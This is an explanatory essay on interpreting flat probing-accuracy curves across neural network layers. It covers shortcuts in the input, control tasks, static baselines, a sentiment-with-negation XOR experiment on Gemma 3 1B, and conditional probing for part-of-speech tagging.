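# Does flat probing accuracy across layers indicate an early shortcut or an emergent representation?

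## What a probe measures at each layer and why a curve can be flat

Probing is a way to study what information a neural network holds at each layer. A researcher runs labelled examples through the network, records its activations (the vectors of numbers each layer produces) and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from one layer's activations. If the probe predicts well on examples it wasn't trained on, the label is readable from that layer. Training a separate probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, called a layer profile.

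*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to image networks and found that probe accuracy improved almost steadily with depth. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error fell from 0.99 at the raw pixels to 0.31 near the top of the network. Language models often show a different profile, and sometimes accuracy is about as high at the first layer as at the last. It is then unclear what the network has contributed. The probe may be using a shortcut, which is a cue such as a word or a prompt format that correlates with the label in this dataset but isn't the property of interest. Or the network may work out the property in its first few layers and carry the result forward. The property is then an emergent representation, meaning that the probe could not read it from the input but can read it after the network's computation.

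### From tokens to a layer profile

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a learned vector, called an embedding, for each one. These embeddings make up layer 0. A transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, then passes them through a stack of blocks. Each block has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. A block adds its output to the vector at each position instead of replacing it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls these running vectors the residual stream. At each position, the residual stream at layer 5 is therefore the original embedding plus whatever the first five blocks added.

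The probe is usually linear. Alain and Bengio's version takes the activation vector $h_k$ at layer $k$ and outputs $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_k + b)$, a probability for each class. Training changes only $W$ and $b$, not the network. Fitting such a classifier is a convex problem with no bad local minima, so a difference in accuracy between two layers is unlikely to come from one probe having trained badly.

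Small choices in how a profile is made can affect the result. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probes twelve evenly spaced layers, from the embeddings to the last, and divides its data so that no word occurs in both the training and test sets. This prevents a probe from scoring well by memorising words. The paper also chooses its best layer using separate data from the data it reports. Picking the peak of the reported curve instead would have raised accuracy by between 0.001 and 0.019, depending on the task, so a one-point bump may not mean much.

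Papers also number layers differently. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) uses a 34-block model and stores 35 vectors per prompt because it includes the embedding output. If a paper starts counting after the first block, the vectors at its "first layer" have already been through one round of attention.

### Where the probe reads

A prompt of $n$ tokens has $n$ vectors at every layer, but a probe for a property of the whole prompt needs only one. Researchers mostly use the last token's vector or the average over all tokens. Deep in the network, the choice can make little difference. For sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that averaging raised AUROC (the chance that a positive example outscores a negative one) by 0.006 to 0.015 in three models, and none of the differences was significant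 after correction. At layer 0, however, the choice can determine the result before any training.

In an invented dataset of customer messages labelled angry or calm, the angry ones tend to contain the word "refund". Every prompt ends in the same colon, and the probe reads the vector at that colon. At layer 0 this vector is the colon's embedding, which is identical for every message, so no probe can beat chance. Accuracy is at chance because of where the probe reads, and would be even if "refund" appeared in every angry message and no calm one. In models that add a position vector at the input, the vector at the colon also encodes the prompt's length, which may itself be a cue.

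Now average over the tokens instead. A mean-pooled linear probe, in the form that *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) gives, scores each token vector $x_j$ with the same weights $w$ and averages the scores. At layer 0 every $x_j$ is a row $E_v$ of the embedding table, so the sum can be regrouped by word:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w^\top x_j \;=\; \sum_{v} \frac{n_v}{n}\,\left(w^\top E_v\right)$$

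Here $n_v$ is the number of times word $v$ occurs. Each word has a fixed weight, and the probe adds the weights up. This makes it a bag-of-words classifier, which uses the words present but ignores their order. It will detect "refund" without using any of the network's computation.

One attention layer is enough to bring the same cue to the colon. Elhage and colleagues write the output of an attention head at position $i$ as

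$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij} W_V\, x_j,$$

a weighted sum of the vectors at the positions it attends to, passed through fixed matrices. In the first block the weights $A_{ij}$ depend on the tokens at $i$ and $j$. If the token at $i$ is always a colon and one leaves positional information aside, the head's output there depends on the word counts and on nothing else. The bag of words that was missing at layer 0 is present at layer 1. So a jump from chance to 90% between those layers may be nothing more than "refund" arriving at the place where the probe reads. The feed-forward part of the block can combine words, and some real computation may be mixed in, but the jump alone does not show it.

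This also makes the gain over layer 0 (accuracy at a layer minus accuracy at layer 0 of the same model) an unreliable measure. The gain is a comparison with a bag of words when the probe reads averaged vectors, but with chance when it reads a fixed last token. In the second case, all accuracy above chance counts as the network's contribution, including accuracy that comes from copied cues.

### Information that is present and information that a probe can use

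Alain and Bengio noticed that a rising profile is odd, because each layer computes its output from the layer before and so cannot hold more information about the input than that layer did. By the data-processing inequality, if $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then $I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$, where $I$ is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other.

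Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, take this further. Suppose that a network gives every sentence its own distinct set of vectors. The mapping from sentences to vectors then has an inverse, information survives in both directions, and for any property $T$ of a sentence $S$ with representation $R(S)$,

$$I(T;S) = I(T;R(S)).$$

If different sentences always have different representations, each representation contains exactly as much information about syntax, or anger, as its sentence did. In 2020 it was a mild assumption that the representations differ. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved it for decoder-only transformers, which generate text from left to right. They showed that if a model is randomly initialised and trained for any finite number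 of ordinary steps, two different prompts have different last-token states with probability one. They also compared the states of 100,000 prompts pairwise, about five billion comparisons, and found no two the same. Exceptions require either a deliberate construction, such as giving two tokens the same embedding, or an operation that the proof's smoothness assumptions exclude, such as quantisation.

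A profile of mutual information, taken over all token positions together, would thus be flat for every property in practically every such model. It could not help anyone choose between a shortcut and an emergent representation. (At a single position things are different, since the colon starts with nothing and attention brings information to it.)

What changes with depth is how much a limited reader can extract. In Llama-3.1-8B the two closest prompts in Nikolaou and colleagues' sample were 0.001 apart at layer 1 and 0.620 apart at the last layer. A gap of 0.001 identifies a prompt in principle, but a linear classifier with a few hundred training examples is unlikely to get much out of it. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, use the example of an encrypted document, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text has. Decrypting it adds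 no information and makes the topic far easier to read. To capture the difference they use a measure called $\mathcal{V}$-information. One fixes a family $\mathcal{V}$ of permitted probes, defines the remaining uncertainty about a label $Y$ given a representation $R$ as the loss of the best probe in that family, and subtracts it from the uncertainty without $R$:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y) - \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[R](Y)\right]$$

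Unlike mutual information, this quantity can grow through computation. Plotting linear probe accuracy by layer roughly shows how it changes across layers for linear $\mathcal{V}$.

Stronger probes tend to produce flatter curves, because a perfect probe would undo whatever encoding each layer uses. Pimentel and colleagues still recommend the strongest probe available, since it gives the tightest estimate of mutual information, and they accept that a perfect probe would teach us about language but nothing about the network. Their position is coherent, but anyone who wants to know what the layers do has reason to keep the probe weak.

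### What can make the curve flat

At least four things produce a flat curve above chance, and they can occur together.

The label may be readable in the input, because embeddings are learned in training. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) explains that words favouring the same class tend to occur in similar contexts, so accurate token prediction pushes their embeddings together and a single direction can then summarise the class. A probe at layer 0 can therefore generalise to words it never saw, and keeping training and test words apart does not remove the cue. Depth does not remove it either. In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model places a sentence closer to its paraphrase than to a sentence with similar wording and a different meaning. Errors favouring the similar wording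 continued through the full depth of the models, though they became less frequent in the later layers. The same group trained linear probes to identify the exact input token, which did best in the earliest layers, did worst around the middle and partly recovered afterwards. A shortcut doesn't need the exact token, only a direction that separates "refund" and its neighbours from other words, so a flat curve through the middle layers is poor evidence against one.

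The first blocks may compute the property, and the residual stream may preserve it.

A curve can be flat because accuracy is near its ceiling at every layer. If a probe is 99% accurate at layer 0, accuracy can rise by at most one percentage point at later layers, however much better their representations are. Accuracy is especially prone to this problem because it counts a barely correct prediction the same as one that is correct by a wide margin.

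Finally, a curve may be flat because the probe can fit the labels at every layer, even if the model doesn't represent the property being tested. The paper on falsehood and impossibility has 85 prompts, each with a vector of 2,560 numbers per layer. With that many dimensions, a linear classifier can in general fit any labelling of 85 points, even a random one, so training accuracy would be perfect at every layer and uninformative. To guard against this, the paper shuffles the labels 1,999 times within families of related prompts and compares the real score with the shuffled ones. The problem is harder to notice when a dataset is built from a few dozen templates and the same templates appear in the training and test data. The probe then learns which template goes with which label, which it can do at any layer.

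### The case for early formation

The argument that a flat curve reflects an early and lasting representation starts from the fact that each block adds its output to the residual stream, so a feature that block 2 writes stays there by default. Elhage and colleagues say that information persists in a subspace unless another layer deletes it, and residual streams have hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions. *Talking Heads*, a study of two trained language models, found early layers writing features into small subspaces from which later layers read them. If a property takes little compute and is useful in later layers, computing it once and keeping it is more efficient than building it up slowly, so we should expect a flat curve.

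Some profiles fit this story well. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) probed BERT, an older text-reading model, for which of four sentence constructions a sentence used. Accuracy was near chance (25%) at layer 1 and above 90% from layer 2 through layer 12, whether the probe read the verb, the subject, the object or even the determiner. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) used probes to sort questions into the six levels of Bloom's taxonomy, a scale of how demanding a question is. Accuracy began well above chance (16.7%), which the paper attributes to surface wording, then rose and levelled off. The paper interprets the plateau as a finished estimate that the residual stream preserves.

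If later layers preserve a feature in the same direction, a probe trained on an early layer should still work on a later one. An ordinary layer profile does not test this. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) tested it on models for tabular data. Probes moved from an earlier layer to a later one did better than probes moved the other way, as expected if layers add new features while keeping the old. *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* (2026) got the opposite result for some components of emotion. Accuracy occasionally peaked in very early layers, but the probes trained there did badly on later layers, and the paper suggests they may have relied on superficial cues such as sentence length.

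The transfer test is worth running, but it is not conclusive on its own. The addition rule preserves embeddings just as it preserves computed features. "Refund" enters the stream at layer 0 and stays there by default, so a probe that transfers well may be reading the word itself at every layer. A failed transfer is also ambiguous, since a later block may re-encode a genuine feature along a new direction. Preservation explains why a curve stays level after its first high point, but not why that point is high. If that point is layer 0 and the probe reads an average over tokens, early computation cannot explain it because no block has run yet.

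The BERT curve is harder to judge. If the paper's layer 1 is the embedding output, the jump coincides with the first attention layer, and copied words could account for it. If one block has already run before the jump, that block could have copied words but didn't raise probing accuracy, so the case for computation is stronger.

### Controls and what they exclude

A static baseline is the same probe trained on context-free word vectors or word counts. It measures how well the input words alone predict the label. If a word-count classifier reaches 88% and every layer of the network reaches 89%, the network has added very little that this probe can detect. Layer 0 already is a static baseline when the probe uses averaged vectors, but a probe on a fixed last token needs a separate baseline run. A clear margin over the baseline rules out word counts as the full explanation, but not cues that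 depend on word order, such as a template. Subtracting the baseline's accuracy from the layer's is also misleading when the two contain different information about the label. Conditional probing addresses this by giving the probe both at once.

A variant of this check uses a second model. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) used a probe to predict whether a prompt would set off an unusual mode of response in a 70-billion-parameter model. Balanced accuracy was 0.63 at layer 0, 0.74 at layer 20, and levelled off at 0.83 to 0.87 from layer 36. The same probe reached 0.72 on a one-billion-parameter model that never gave such responses, so a good part of the signal was in the prompts. The remaining 14 points are harder to attribute because, as the paper notes, a larger model may represent the same prompt in more detail.

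An untrained-network baseline keeps the architecture but replaces the learned weights with random ones. It shows how much the probe can extract from the input and the architecture alone, which is often a lot. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Alain and Bengio found that random, untrained layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) recall in *Mechanistic?* that many early probing methods, lacking proper experimental design, seemed to extract more from random embeddings than from trained ones. If probing accuracy is clearly higher on the trained network than on the untrained one, the probe and the architecture can't fully explain the result. A shortcut still could, because training also improves the embeddings that carry the cue.

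The third control replaces the real labels with random ones. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) defines a control task as one where a token's label depends only on the word and is assigned to that word at random. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, the control task gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag and keeps it the same in every sentence. These tags carry no linguistic information, so the probe can succeed only by recognising words and memorising their tags. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

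Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a language model from before transformers became standard, with two layers that use context. They also ran an untrained network on ELMo's word vectors.

| Representation | Linear probe: accuracy | Linear probe: selectivity | Probe with one hidden layer: accuracy | Probe with one hidden layer: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 20.6 | 97.1 | 1.6 |
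| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 26.0 | 97.3 | 4.5 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 31.4 | 97.0 | 8.8 |

The three have nearly the same accuracy, and the differences are even smaller with the stronger probe. Their selectivity differs by more than ten points under the linear probe. Accuracy on the control task fell from 75.7 on the untrained network to 65.2 at layer 2, so word identity became harder to use while accuracy on the real tagging task hardly changed. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the probe on layer 2 must be relying on something other than the word itself. This is the clearest demonstration that accuracy can stay flat across layers while the representation changes.

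Pimentel and colleagues object that selectivity penalises memorisation, which is a legitimate part of knowing a language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the premise that only the probe can learn a control task. Its method, which replaces the classifier with a trained prompt, reached 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, although other tests had suggested that the method learned little. A representation that makes words easy to identify helps with any task defined on words, random or not. This is a good objection, but it does little to weaken the comparison between ELMo's layers, where the aim is to find out how easily the probe can identify words.

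The larger limitation of selectivity is that it doesn't detect shortcuts. A probe that relies on the word "refund" does well on anger and badly on random labels, because the word predicts anger but not the random labels, so its selectivity is high. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, goes too far in treating high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the target property. High selectivity makes it unlikely that the probe's accuracy comes from memorisation, but the accuracy could still come from cues in the input.

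Control tasks are more informative when researchers design them around the specific cue they suspect. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probed whether transplanting a hidden state from a model's written reasoning would let the model recover an answer. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could score well by detecting a state's position in the text. One control therefore gave all states at a position the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes kept a positive selectivity against the second control, averaging 0.284 and 0.263 AUROC in the two models. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled whole label sequences between examples and found control accuracy at baseline in every layer, which rules out the probe's capacity as the source of its near-perfect scores.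 For a dataset made from templates, a control for the template cue would give all examples from the same template one random label.

None of these controls fixes a ceiling effect. Fixing it requires using harder examples, scoring the probe by its loss in bits instead of its accuracy, or training the probe on fewer examples. Hewitt and Liang credit the last idea to Zhang and Bowman, who found that probes predicted part of speech almost equally well from trained and untrained networks until the probes were given fewer training examples.

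*Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) found a delayed rise, not a flat curve, when it probed a robot-control model for how far along a task the robot was. There was no signal in layers 0 to 4, then a rise at layers 5 and 6 and a plateau until the final layer. A model can copy from the input at any depth, so the late rise doesn't rule out copying, but the five layers without a signal at least indicate that the probe couldn't easily read task progress from the input. The table lists the possible interpretations of each curve shape before any control has been run.

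| Shape of the layer profile | Example | Readings it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Above chance at layer 0, then flat | "Refund" with averaged vectors | Cue in the input; probe has learned the templates; ceiling hiding later improvement |
| Chance at layer 0, jump within the first blocks, then flat | *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT*, if its layer 1 is the embeddings | Words copied to the reading position; early computation, then preservation |
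| Above chance at layer 0, rise, plateau | *From Behavior to Mechanism* | Cue in the input plus computed information; the same cue becoming easier to read |
| Chance for several layers, rise, plateau | *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* | Computation in the middle layers; late copying of a cue |
| Early peak that does not transfer to later layers | *Mechanistic Decoding of Cognitive Constructs in Large Language Models* | Surface cue, with a separate representation later; one feature re-encoded in a new direction |
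| Near 100% at every layer, layer 0 included | A task that is too easy | Cue in the input; probe has learned the templates; in either case the ceiling hides any later improvement |

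## Sentiment in a small language model, with and without negation

In *A probe at layer 0 is a lie detector for your experiment*, Leung (2026) probed Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google with 26 blocks, and got an almost perfectly flat accuracy curve. Leung worked out why, then changed the label so that the curve had to start at chance.

### Plain sentiment

Leung put positive and negative adjectives into fixed sentence templates, averaged the activations over the tokens of each prompt, and trained a logistic regression probe at each of 27 points, including layer 0. Leung used 144 training prompts and 48 held-out prompts, with equal numbers of each class. Held-out accuracy was 1.000 at layer 0 and stayed there through most of the network. It fell to about 0.96 to 0.98 in the deepest layers, or one or two mistakes in 48 prompts.

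The probe was therefore reading a cue in the input. Leung had nevertheless used two standard controls, and both gave reassuring results.

The first was a vocabulary-disjoint split, in which no adjective in the held-out prompts occurred in training. But "glorious" is close to "wonderful" in embedding space, so a probe that separates "wonderful" from "terrible" will usually put "glorious" on the correct side even if "glorious" was not in its training data.

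The second control was selectivity, with labels shuffled across prompts. Selectivity doesn't distinguish a word cue from a computed property, so a high value was expected. But its peak of 0.73, at layer 3, is strange. With two balanced classes, a probe trained on random labels should score about 0.5, which would make selectivity about 0.5 too. A selectivity of 0.73 means the control probe scored only 0.27, or 13 of 48 prompts. This is probably because prompts with similar adjectives or the same template fall on the same side of whatever direction the control probe learns, so the probe gets them right or wrong together. If so, the 48 prompts amount to fewer than 48 independent tests.

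What did expose the problem was layer 0 itself, and only because Leung averaged over tokens instead of reading a fixed last one.

### A label that no single word gives away

For the second experiment Leung kept the model and the method and changed the label to

$$\text{net sentiment} = \text{adjective polarity} \oplus \text{negation},$$

where $\oplus$ is exclusive-or (XOR). "Wonderful" and "not terrible" are positive, while "terrible" and "not wonderful" are negative. Both classes contain both kinds of adjective, and both contain negated and plain sentences, so neither word predicts the label without the other. This time there were 192 training prompts and 64 held-out ones. The right-hand column converts Leung's accuracies into prompts.

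| Layer | Held-out accuracy | Correct out of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.59 | 38 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 41 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 36 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 47 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 56 |
| 6 | 0.97 | 62 |
| 7 | 0.98 | 63 |
| 8 | 1.000 | 64 |

After layer 8 the curve stays at the ceiling. A probe with shuffled labels stayed near chance throughout.

The failure at layer 0 follows from the design, and the proof is short. A linear probe on the average of $n$ token embeddings predicts "positive" when $\frac{1}{n}\sum_j w^\top x_j + b > 0$. Multiplying by $n$ turns this into a sum of one fixed score per token, $u(x) = w^\top x + b$, so sentence length drops out. Now take four sentences from one template: "The film was wonderful", "The film was terrible", and the same two with "not" before the adjective. Let $t$ be the total score of the template words. To classify the plain sentences correctly, the probe needs

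$$t + u(\text{wonderful}) > 0 > t + u(\text{terrible}),$$

and therefore $u(\text{wonderful}) > u(\text{terrible})$. The negated sentences require

$$t + u(\text{not}) + u(\text{wonderful}) < 0 < t + u(\text{not}) + u(\text{terrible}),$$

and therefore $u(\text{wonderful}) < u(\text{terrible})$. No choice of $w$ and $b$ satisfies both. (If an adjective has several tokens, their scores add up and the argument is the same.)

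The proof shows that a probe must get at least one of the four sentences wrong, so it could still score 75%, for example by missing only "not terrible". Logistic regression doesn't find such a solution here because the two classes have almost the same average embedding, which leaves almost nothing to fit. Still, 75% is the baseline for the later layers. If the held-out set consists of matched groups of four like this one, word identities alone could produce every score before the 0.88 at layer 5, including the 0.73 at layer 4. The earlier variation (38, 41, then 36 correct) is too small to interpret.

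Copying can't explain the rise either, which is an advantage over ordinary labels. Suppose an attention head copies "not" to the adjective's position. If this adds the same vector for every adjective, the probe's score is still the sum of one term for the adjective and one for "not", so the proof applies. To produce the rise, the effect of "not" has to depend on the adjective at some step in the network.

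A nonlinear probe could probably have solved the task at layer 0. Write $a = 1$ for a positive adjective and $-1$ for a negative one, and $g = 1$ for a plain sentence and $-1$ for a negated one. Net sentiment is then

$$a\,g = |a+g| - 1.$$

The first experiment showed that a linear probe can read $a$ from the averaged embeddings, and the presence of "not" should be just as easy to read. Two hidden units are enough to compute an absolute value, so a probe with two hidden units could easily have produced a flat curve at the ceiling again. The rise shows that the network turns a combination of two words into something a linear probe can read.

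It is less clear that the combination represents sentiment. Trained models sometimes make even pointless combinations of features linearly readable, so it would be worth testing a third label, adjective polarity XOR whether the sentence begins with "Alice:" or "Bob:". If a probe also reached 1.000 on that label by layer 8, the curve for negation would be little evidence of how the model handles meaning. If accuracy stayed near chance, the case for a representation of net sentiment would be much stronger.

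The evidence is also thin, since it comes from one personal blog post about one model, with templated sentences. When a probe classifies all 48 held-out prompts correctly, the one-sided 95% lower bound on its true accuracy is $0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.94$, and for 64 out of 64 it is about 0.95. Both bounds assume independent prompts, which the odd selectivity figure makes doubtful. Two layers that both score 1.000 could therefore differ in true accuracy by several points, and Leung acknowledges that a plateau at the ceiling can't show how well separated the classes are. One also shouldn't expect accuracy on plain sentiment to be flat across layers outside templates, since *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found sentiment easiest to detect in the middle layers of *Llama* models.

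I think the evidence for the XOR claim is convincing, because the proof provides most of the support and the rise from 32 to 64 correct is far too large to be noise.

### Readable negation and negation that the model uses

Leung cautions that layer 8 is where this probe can read the label, not necessarily where the model computes it. Two studies that intervened on the network suggest how far apart those places can be.

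Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, used prompts such as "An animal that is not an amphibian is a", each paired with a version without "not". At the position of the negated word, a linear classifier could tell the two versions apart almost perfectly by layer 4 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. The model only needs to copy the presence of "not" to that position for this to work, since that is what the classifier labels. To find which layers mattered for the answer, they stopped the last token from attending to anything except itself and the first token, a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they did this around layer 14. They also translated the attention outputs into vocabulary words, and at the same depth these outputs most often promoted words that fit the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not gas".

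Even so, the model preferred the correct word on only 50.5% of the negated prompts, compared with 95.2% of the plain ones. Blocking attention from a later layer onwards raised accuracy on the negated prompts to 67.8%. Some of the later attention was promoting the answer to the prompt without "not". A probe may therefore detect negation perfectly even when the model's output doesn't reflect it.

The experiments in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2* (Hatua, 2025) point to the same conclusion. Hatua swapped activations between paired sentences, one layer at a time, and measured the change in predicted sentiment. The effect was strongest in layers 0 to 3 for pairs that differed in a sentiment word, and in layer 11, the last, for simple negation. The late peak calls for some caution because the sentiment prediction came from a probe on the final layer, and a swap at layer 11 changes that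 probe's input almost directly.

### How much the words explain when the label can't be redesigned

Most properties can't be rewritten as an XOR, so the usual alternative is to compare the probe with a static baseline. This is often TF-IDF, a word count that gives more weight to words found in few documents. For classifying ten emotions, *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports accuracies of 54.6% for TF-IDF, 54.5% for a probe on the token embeddings, and 63.6% for a probe at layer 11, with chance at 10%. The words alone thus account for most of the layer-11 probe's accuracy, and the network adds about nine points.

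The two baselines agree closely there, but they can differ because TF-IDF has to learn every word's meaning from the training labels, while embeddings already contain that information from pretraining. In Leung's first experiment, a word-count classifier would score about 50%, because it has no weight for adjectives it never saw, while the embedding probe scored 100%. Someone who ran only the word-count baseline would have wrongly attributed that roughly 50-point gap to the model's computation.

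This weakens an argument in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026). On sentiment, TF-IDF scored 0.834 and a method using model activations scored about 0.97, a gap the paper attributes to composed meanings such as "not bad". But its TF-IDF features include pairs of adjacent words, so the baseline could learn "not bad" if the phrase was common enough. Better representations of rare words might explain as much of the gap. A probe on averaged embeddings would help separate the two explanations.

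*Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* has a similar gap between TF-IDF, which reached 73%, and the probes, which plateaued at about 90%. Its 1,128 questions, 188 for each level of Bloom's taxonomy, tend to contain verbs that indicate the level, such as "define" for the lowest, "compare" for the middle, and "design" for the highest. The TF-IDF result fits the paper's view that wording accounts for the high accuracy of the first layers. The probes reached about 90% at layer 2 in Qwen, layer 4 in Llama and in a DeepSeek model derived from Llama, and layer 11 in Gemma.

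The paper can't directly show whether the 17-point margin comes from the model's computation, because it has no averaged-embedding score to compare with. The probes read the final token, and layer 1 is the output of the first block. A baseline on sentence embeddings, which do bring in pretrained knowledge, reached only 62%. This counts somewhat against the rare-word explanation, though sentence embeddings may also discard the phrasing that matters here. The better evidence for computation is that the probes mostly confused neighbouring levels, while the text classifiers' mistakes were more scattered. However, the probes also confused "Apply" with "Create", which aren't adjacent. A possible explanation given in the paper is that both use imperative instructions. If so, the wording still influenced the probes after the curve had levelled off.

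### Test questions with misleading words

Choo, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structured but Silent*, built a test set in which the wording suggests the wrong answer. Their probes predict whether an AI agent handling a request must fetch outside information (Source), calculate or compare (Transformation), and change something in the outside world (World Effect). A prediction counts as jointly correct only if all three yes-or-no answers are right, which guessing would achieve 12.5% of the time.

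On 920 ordinary requests, probes on Llama 3.1 8B were jointly correct 94.02% of the time, compared with 83.26% for a bag-of-words classifier. The probes' accuracy looks rather flat across layers, but the profile begins only after the first block. On 160 validation requests, accuracy at layer 1 was already 0.90 for Source, 0.93 for Transformation and 0.87 for World Effect, and it peaked at 0.99 on each axis, at layers 14, 7 and 16 respectively. However, the number of mistakes fell from 16, 12 and 21 at layer 1 to one per axis at the peaks.

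The deceptive set has 220 requests. One describes a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 USB-C cables, and asks how many cables the report lists. The answer is in the request, but the phrase "Current Stock" suggests looking up live inventory. Each axis's row in the table covers only the requests designed to mislead on that axis.

| Accuracy (%) | Llama 3.1 8B probe | Bag of words | Word and character sequences | E5 sentence embeddings |
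|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 72.73 | 61.04 | 64.94 | 55.84 |
| Transformation | 67.14 | 44.29 | 44.29 | 55.71 |
| World Effect | 97.26 | 79.45 | 76.71 | 75.34 |
| Jointly correct, all 220 requests | 60.45 | 38.64 | 35.91 | 37.27 |

The probe's lead over bag-of-words doubles, from about 11 points to 22, and probes on three other models did about as well (58.18% to 62.27%). E5 has pretrained knowledge of words but does no better than counting them, so vocabulary alone probably doesn't explain the lead. World Effect is weaker evidence than Transformation because its labels follow the literal verb, so most of the task is recognising verbs. For example, "find a hotel" never counts as a change, even if the user plainly means to book one. On Transformation, the text classifiers are close to chance and the probe isn't, though the estimate is rough with 70 requests.

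A language model also screened the deceptive requests and rejected those it classified as ambiguous or labelled differently. This screening may favour requests that language models represent well.

The probes still scored 34 points lower on the deceptive set than on the ordinary set, and the reason is hard to determine. They were trained on ordinary requests, where misleading words are rare and the obvious cue is usually right. A probe trained on such data will put weight on the cue even if the model also represents the real property, so a mistake on the USB-C question may come from the probe rather than the model. Leung's design avoids this problem by removing the single-word cue from the training data as well. Choo and colleagues also scored the deceptive set only at the layers they had already chosen. Running the same 220 requests through the layer-1 probes would show whether the advantage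 over word counts is present after one block or develops later.

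## Part of speech, and measuring what later layers add to the input

Part of speech can't be turned into an XOR, and the word alone is usually enough to identify it. In English, "the" is almost always a determiner. "Walk" is harder because it is a verb in "they walk home" and a noun in "a long walk". A probe can therefore get a tag right by recognising the word or by using what the network has added from the rest of the sentence, and a layer profile mixes correct answers from both sources.

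Hewitt and colleagues trained linear probes on RoBERTa, a language model with twelve blocks, to assign each word one of 17 coarse part-of-speech tags. Accuracy was 90.8% at layer 0, 97.5% at layer 2 and 96.9% at layer 12, varying by only 0.7 points from layer 2 onwards. Over those ten layers, the word-based part of the signal decays and the contextual part hardly changes, even though the flat accuracy makes it look as if the model finishes tagging within two blocks and carries the result to the top.

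### Subtracting a baseline or conditioning on it

The simplest way to allow for the words is to train one probe on a layer $\phi$ and another on a baseline $B$, here the word's own embedding at layer 0, and subtract:

$$\mathrm{Perf}(\phi) - \mathrm{Perf}(B)$$

Hewitt and colleagues show how this can mislead by imagining a representation that encodes only the tags that the word itself doesn't determine. Ambiguous words are fairly rare, so a probe on this representation would do worse than a probe on the embedding. The difference would be negative, even though the representation contains exactly the contextual information the researcher is looking for.

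Conditional probing gives the baseline to both probes:

$$\mathrm{Perf}([B;\phi]) - \mathrm{Perf}([B;\mathbf{0}])$$

The brackets join two vectors end to end, and $\mathbf{0}$ is a vector of zeros that takes the layer's place. The score now measures only what the layer adds to $B$, so a layer is not penalized for omitting information that $B$ already contains.

Both formulas have a meaning in terms of usable information. Let performance be the probe's cross-entropy loss with the sign reversed. The loss of the best probe in the family $\mathcal{V}$ is the remaining uncertainty $H_{\mathcal{V}}$, so the subtraction estimates

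$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|\phi) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y),$$

while conditional probing estimates

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(\phi \to Y \mid B) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B,\phi).$$

Taking the first quantity away from the second leaves

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|\phi) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y|B,\phi) = I_{\mathcal{V}}(B \to Y \mid \phi).$$

The difference between the two measures is therefore how much the embedding adds to a probe that already has the layer's representation. The embedding adds information about the word that the layer has lost, or at least no longer encodes in a form a linear probe can use.

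The conditional gain is never negative for the best possible probe, because a linear probe on the pair can set all its weights on $\phi$ to zero, which makes it a probe on $B$ alone. Hewitt and colleagues build this into their definition by requiring every probe family to include members that ignore any given input. Measured gains can still fall slightly below zero, because real probes are trained on limited data.

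A decomposition by Zhu and Rudzicz, which *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) summarises, explains what a change in the loss means. For a representation $R$ and a probe $f$,

$$\text{loss} = H(Y) - I(Y;R) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(p(Y|R)\,\|\,f[R]\right)\right],$$

where the last term measures how far the probe's probabilities are from the true ones. If two layers have the same mutual information with the label, the whole difference in loss comes from that term.

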